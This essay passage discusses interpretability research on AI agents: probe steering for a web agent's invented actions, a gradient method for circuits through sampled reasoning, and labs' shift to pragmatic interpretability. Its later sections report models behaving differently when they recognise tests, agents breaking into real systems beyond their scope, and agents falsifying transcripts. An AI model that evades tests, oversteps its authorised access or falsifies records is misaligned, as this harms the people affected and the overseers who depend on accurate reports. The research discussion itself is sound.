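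The researchers first tried to cause the failure by disrupting one component at a time during valid actions. They added noise to single attention heads and multiplied the output of single MLP blocks by ten. Some of these changes made the model name elements that didn't exist, but the names were mostly nonsense. Amplifying one block produced a long string of zeros, while the natural errors were plausible names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". So a component that causes invented actions when disrupted isn't necessarily responsible for the ones that occur naturally.

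They then tried to fix the failure by tripling the output of some heads and halving that of some MLP blocks, or by steering along a direction from a probe trained to predict invented actions.

| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads with the largest measured effects, MLP blocks 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| All heads in layer 22, MLP blocks 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
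| All heads in layers 22 and 27, MLP blocks 22–24 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% |

The second row was the best result from an extensive search over components. At the dataset's error rate, it would fix about 29 of every 1,000 actions and break 16, while steering would fix about 277 and break 47.

Aghzal and colleagues take the poor component results as evidence that the computation is distributed. That's reasonable, but scaling a component up or down is a crude test. A head could be essential for choosing a real element, yet tripling its output might not improve the choice.

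Locating the responsible part of the input went a little better. Adding noise to the action list lowered the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding it to the task description left the probability at 0.67, so the list clearly matters. Restoring the clean state in the last layer brought back 0.36, but the model computes its answer directly from that state, so this doesn't locate the mechanism. Restoring the best single attention or MLP block brought back less than 0.08.

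The list was also not always necessary. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier. When the researchers corrupted the list in those steps, the agent took the element from its record of past actions and made the same choice. The list and the record form an OR gate, as the two components did in the earlier example. Averaging the two kinds of step would make the list look moderately important in all of them, even though it determines the choice in some and isn't needed in the rest.

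To create matched pairs, the researchers removed the valid action the model had chosen from the list of options. The model then invented an element only 38% of the time and otherwise chose another valid action. After one step, the two runs had reached different pages and were no longer comparable. Patching within the first step may still be possible. An analyst could keep the 38% of pairs that worked, much as Jenner and colleagues kept a small share of chess puzzles, and limit the conclusions to pages where removing one option leads the agent to invent another.

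The most useful results came from the probe, which predicted invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80. It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Steering along the direction can change the outcome, but much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The direction therefore depends on the prompt's format and may not represent anything as general as "this element doesn't exist". The study counts any action on the list as valid, so a corrected action is not necessarily a good one. Sparse autoencoders that others had trained on the model revealed no interpretable features behind the failure.

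### Taking gradients through sampled text

Sampling makes it hard to use EAP-IG to find circuits that span a whole chain of reasoning. The method would be attractive for this because it scores every edge from a few passes, but it relies on gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a slight change in a signal. A slight change either leaves the next sampled word the same or swaps it for a different one, so there is no useful gradient.

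The probabilities of the words do change smoothly. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a blog post, proposes using them in the way that reinforcement learning does. As in Edge Pruning, each edge $e$ gets a number $z_e$ that mixes its clean signal ($z_e=1$) with its corrupted one ($z_e=0$). Let $\tau$ be a sampled text, including the final action, with probability $p_z(\tau)$ and loss $L(\tau)$. The expected loss is

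$$J(z)=\sum_\tau p_z(\tau)\,L(\tau)$$

Since the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, and the log probability of a text is the sum over its tokens,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_e}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_z}\left[L(\tau)\sum_t\frac{\partial \log p_z(\tau_t\mid\tau_{<t})}{\partial z_e}\right]$$

Every term on the right is an ordinary gradient through one pass, and the analyst estimates the average by sampling many texts. (If the loss also depends on $z$ directly, its own gradient has to be added.) EAP-IG's averaging then works as before, with all the edges moving together from corrupted to clean:

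$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_e}\right|_{z=k/m}$$

The same formula should cover tool use, because the probability of a tool's reply to a given request doesn't depend on $z$ and so drops out of the gradient. The analyst still has to run the tool for every sample. The analyst can also give an edge a separate $z$ at each step, to find out at which steps the edge matters.

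The weakness of this estimate is that it is noisy. Suppose the reasoning contains one sampled word, "left" or "right", and the agent follows it. "Left" is correct and has a probability of $0.5+0.4z$, so the expected loss is $0.5-0.4z$ and the edge's true score is −0.4. At $z=1$, nine samples in ten are "left", which has zero loss and contributes 0 to the estimate. The tenth is "right" and contributes −0.4/0.1 = −4. The average is correct, but with ten samples there is a 35% chance of never drawing "right" and scoring the edge at 0. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true score would take about 900 samples. Real reasoning has hundreds of sampled words, and each adds more noise.

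There are no early results on how serious this is. The post's author had not implemented the method, partly because common software for generating text quickly can't mix clean and corrupted inputs. One reader objected that long chains of reasoning may be too chaotic for such estimates, since a tiny early change can alter everything after it. The author replied that no method will estimate the effect well if the system is truly chaotic, and that otherwise it might be less noisy to rerun the agent many times with and without a component. In the example above, about 210 runs of each kind would reach the same accuracy, but only for one edge, while the 900 samples score every edge at once.

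### Why the laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that near-complete understanding still seemed far off, while partial understanding had already proved useful. They also acknowledge that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

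Their main example of partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025) says in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this simple steering did better than more complex methods.

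The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately its sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. So the team now chooses a measurable task linked to a safety goal and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's reasoning.

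Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of networks' mechanisms, but over the past year has turned to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide. Another is that AI agents have caused real incidents that need to be explained.

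Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At first, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

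That is a question about what the model represented when it acted, and answering it doesn't require a circuit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one tool for answering it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved in *Circuits Updates*, reads out concepts from the middle layers with one linear map per layer.

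Such tools have the same limits as probes. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, which it can do even if some of its statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Even a true description shows only that the model represented the idea of a test, not that this idea led to the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation describes the models' conduct at a much higher level than a circuit would.

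Relying on transcripts alone also has risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a good reason to examine activations, though it doesn't show whether investigators need full mechanisms or just better probes.

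### The case for still seeking full mechanisms

The ambitious goal still has defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared it to building a precise MRI scanner for AI models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. One reply to the DeepMind post argues that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that improves the metric will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

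The dispute is mostly about which kind of work will reduce risk soonest. Nanda and colleagues don't claim that full reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

The ambitious side can point to the web agent. Steering fixed 85% of the invented actions, which would count as a success on a practical benchmark, but much of the effect disappeared when the format of the action list changed slightly. Someone who knew what the direction did inside the network might have predicted this. A pragmatist could answer that testing a second format takes far less work than finding the mechanism, as it did here. But someone has to think to vary the format before the agent encounters a new one in use.
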